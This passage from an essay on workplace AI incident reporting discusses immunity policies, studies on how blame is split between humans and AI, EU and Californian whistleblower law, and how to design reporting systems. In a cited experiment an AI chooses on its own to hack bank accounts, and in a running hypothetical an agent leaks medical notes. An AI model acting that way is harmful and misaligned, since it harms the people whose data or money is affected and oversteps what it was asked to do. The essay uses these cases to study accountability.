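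Another objection is that immunity protects reckless people, who could file a report whenever they expect to get caught. The FAA limits this by excluding crimes, deliberate violations and recent offenders, but it then has to decide what counts as deliberate. A strict reading of "deliberate" would exclude the handler, who shared the folder on purpose but never meant to leak the notes. An insurer that wants staff to report shortcuts should exclude less, perhaps only intended harm, concealment and repeating an act after a specific warning.

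If a company offers immunity to employees who report AI incidents, some reckless people will escape punishment. Suppose the company has 100 incidents a year that only the employee involved knows about, and 10 of them involve recklessness. If it punishes people who report their own recklessness, it might hear about 10 incidents and discipline one person. If it offers immunity, it might hear about 60 and discipline nobody. It would give up one punishment to learn about 50 more incidents, and the other nine reckless employees would have escaped either way. Immunity would be less worthwhile if it made people more careless. Aviation's 10-day deadline and clean-record requirement may help prevent that.

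### Who gets blamed when AI is involved

The handler can lose her job even though it was the agent that chose to attach the medical notes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect and the pilots mishandled the plane. She argues that the pilots' mistakes got more attention than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

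Recent experiments partly support this idea. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. They varied who chose the goal and the method, then asked people to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
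| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the AI more when it had chosen the harmful method, but they still gave the user about 49 points when the AI had chosen everything. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, people rated the user as less of a cause but did not lower their ratings of the AI. An investigator who considers only the user and the AI may therefore blame the user more than one who also considers the developer.

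Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments about two-member bank lending teams that had done something wrong, such as rejecting loan applicants from a protected group, where it was unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. A second experiment suggested that this was because people saw the AI as less autonomous. However, participants risked nothing by accepting responsibility in an imaginary bank, and an employee who might be dismissed could answer differently.

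Labels can shift responsibility the other way. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 managers. All participants checked the same document full of errors, which the researchers attributed to a person, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Framing the AI as an employee led managers to find 18% fewer errors, and to assign 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

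These results fit together if people blame an AI more when it seems to act on its own. Calling an agent a colleague may therefore protect the handler from some blame, but it may also make her less likely to notice the agent's mistakes, and therefore to report them.

An AI can't pay damages or receive a warning, so its share of the blame has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm and divide fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

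In one case, three jurors had started with the same split: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it roughly in proportion to the other shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its fault shifted to the user or the victim. Much of this shift was proportional, as with the second juror. On a stricter measure, which counts only shifts beyond a proportional split, the figure fell to 27%, and the user gained fault in 16 of 95 judgments (17%). The moral crumple zone therefore appears in these results, but only in a minority of judgments.

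Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate an employer separately from the employee using the AI. Their experiments therefore can't show how much people would blame the insurer for choosing the agent, writing the folder rule and setting the handler's workload.

### Reporting to a provider

Employees who think a guardrail blocked them wrongly can tell the provider. Anthropic asks users to report such blocks through a feedback button and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* lists the details to include when reporting repeated blocks on harmless or authorised work: the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID, a redacted description of the task and the organisation's workspace name.

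These details help engineers find the fault, but they could also identify an individual. Neither company's instructions include a promise like the FAA's that a report won't count against the person who sends it. An employer that wants its staff to report false positives could collect the reports itself and forward them without names. It would also have a list of mistaken blocks to check before judging anyone's trigger count.

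### Duties under EU law

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers that use high-risk AI systems to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities, when they identify a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

An agent that emails repair estimates is probably not high-risk. But according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system can count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines if its provider markets it for broad use without excluding high-risk purposes. Some general office assistants might therefore fall under the high-risk rules.

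Under the GDPR, an employer must normally tell the data protection regulator about a leak of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A leak of forty people's medical notes would probably have to be reported. The insurer therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to want the handler to speak up quickly.

### Whistleblower protection

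Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, and they differ in whether they cover an ordinary employee at a company that merely uses AI.

| Law or channel | Whom it covers | Would it cover the claims handler? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Anyone who learns through work of a suspected breach of the EU laws it covers | Yes, if she reasonably believes the leak broke such a law |
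| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to AI providers that the office supervises | Unclear, and it concerns providers' conduct |
| EU AI Office's complaints tool | Anyone, but not anonymously | Yes, for a suspected AI Act breach involving a system the office supervises |
| California's frontier AI law | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves managing critical safety risks | No |
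| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee who reasonably believes an activity broke the law | Yes, if she reports to a public agency or to someone at work with authority over her or the problem |

The EU directive is the strongest of these for ordinary staff. Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblowing, explain that it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and already covered data protection before then. Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that the report wasn't the reason.

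The insurer might be able to prove that. It could argue that it gave the handler a warning for sharing the folder and would have done so however it found out. The directive protects people from punishment for reporting, but it doesn't excuse what they report about themselves.

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says it is open to people "professionally connected" to providers. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support organisation, reads it as open to anyone who learned of a provider's practices through work. On that reading, an employee of a customer firm could use it to report only the provider's practices, not her own employer's folder rule. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says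 the separate complaints tool requires no professional connection.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It protects safety staff at the companies that train the most advanced models when they disclose a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The state must provide a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but a misdirected email is far too minor to count as one.

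### Ways to protect people who report

An employer can offer more protection than the law requires. The evidence for the main options varies in strength, and none of it comes from a trial involving workplace AI.

| Design | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety reports out of disciplinary files | Decades of use in US aviation, without a comparison group | An analyst may find the same prompt in the log |
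| Limited immunity | The rise in Danish air traffic reports, though the law also made reporting compulsory | Someone still has to judge what is deliberate |
| Anonymous reporting | AI developers and the EU use it, but this doesn't show that it increases reports of AI problems | The details often identify the person |
| Review triggers by team or task, without names | Safety research that favours fixing machines over singling out accident-prone workers | It misses failures that set off no guardrail |

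Anonymity is harder to provide for AI incidents than for many other complaints. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, to let its employees report concerns about non-compliance anonymously. That might work for an engineer who thinks the company skipped a safety test, because dozens of colleagues may know about it. But the details of an AI incident can identify the person reporting it if, for example, only one employee at an insurer emailed a particular garage on Thursday. The EU's whistleblower tool lets officials ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions through a secure inbox, but that doesn't solve this problem.

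Separating reporting from discipline and granting limited immunity would do more for the claims handler. A small safety team with no role in discipline could receive her report. It would include a claims specialist, much as NASA uses pilots, mechanics and former controllers to analyse reports. The team would tell security about the leak and the broken filter but would not pass on her explanation for sharing the folder. If security then found her prompt in the log, the insurer would coach her rather than warn her, provided that she had reported promptly and no exclusion applied.

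A monthly review of triggers by team, without names, could run alongside this. It wouldn't have caught the handler's email, but it might show that triggers involving whole folders had doubled since the agent's deployment. Reviewers would have to combine very small teams, because a chart for a department with one toxicologist would identify her even without her name.

The insurer could introduce the policy in half its departments first and compare the number of reports. A rise wouldn't mean that those departments had become more dangerous, as Edmondson's study of nurses illustrates. The insurer could also look at incidents it learned about in other ways, such as through customers' complaints, and check what share of them employees had already reported. If that share rises from one in ten to one in two, staff are probably telling the insurer more.
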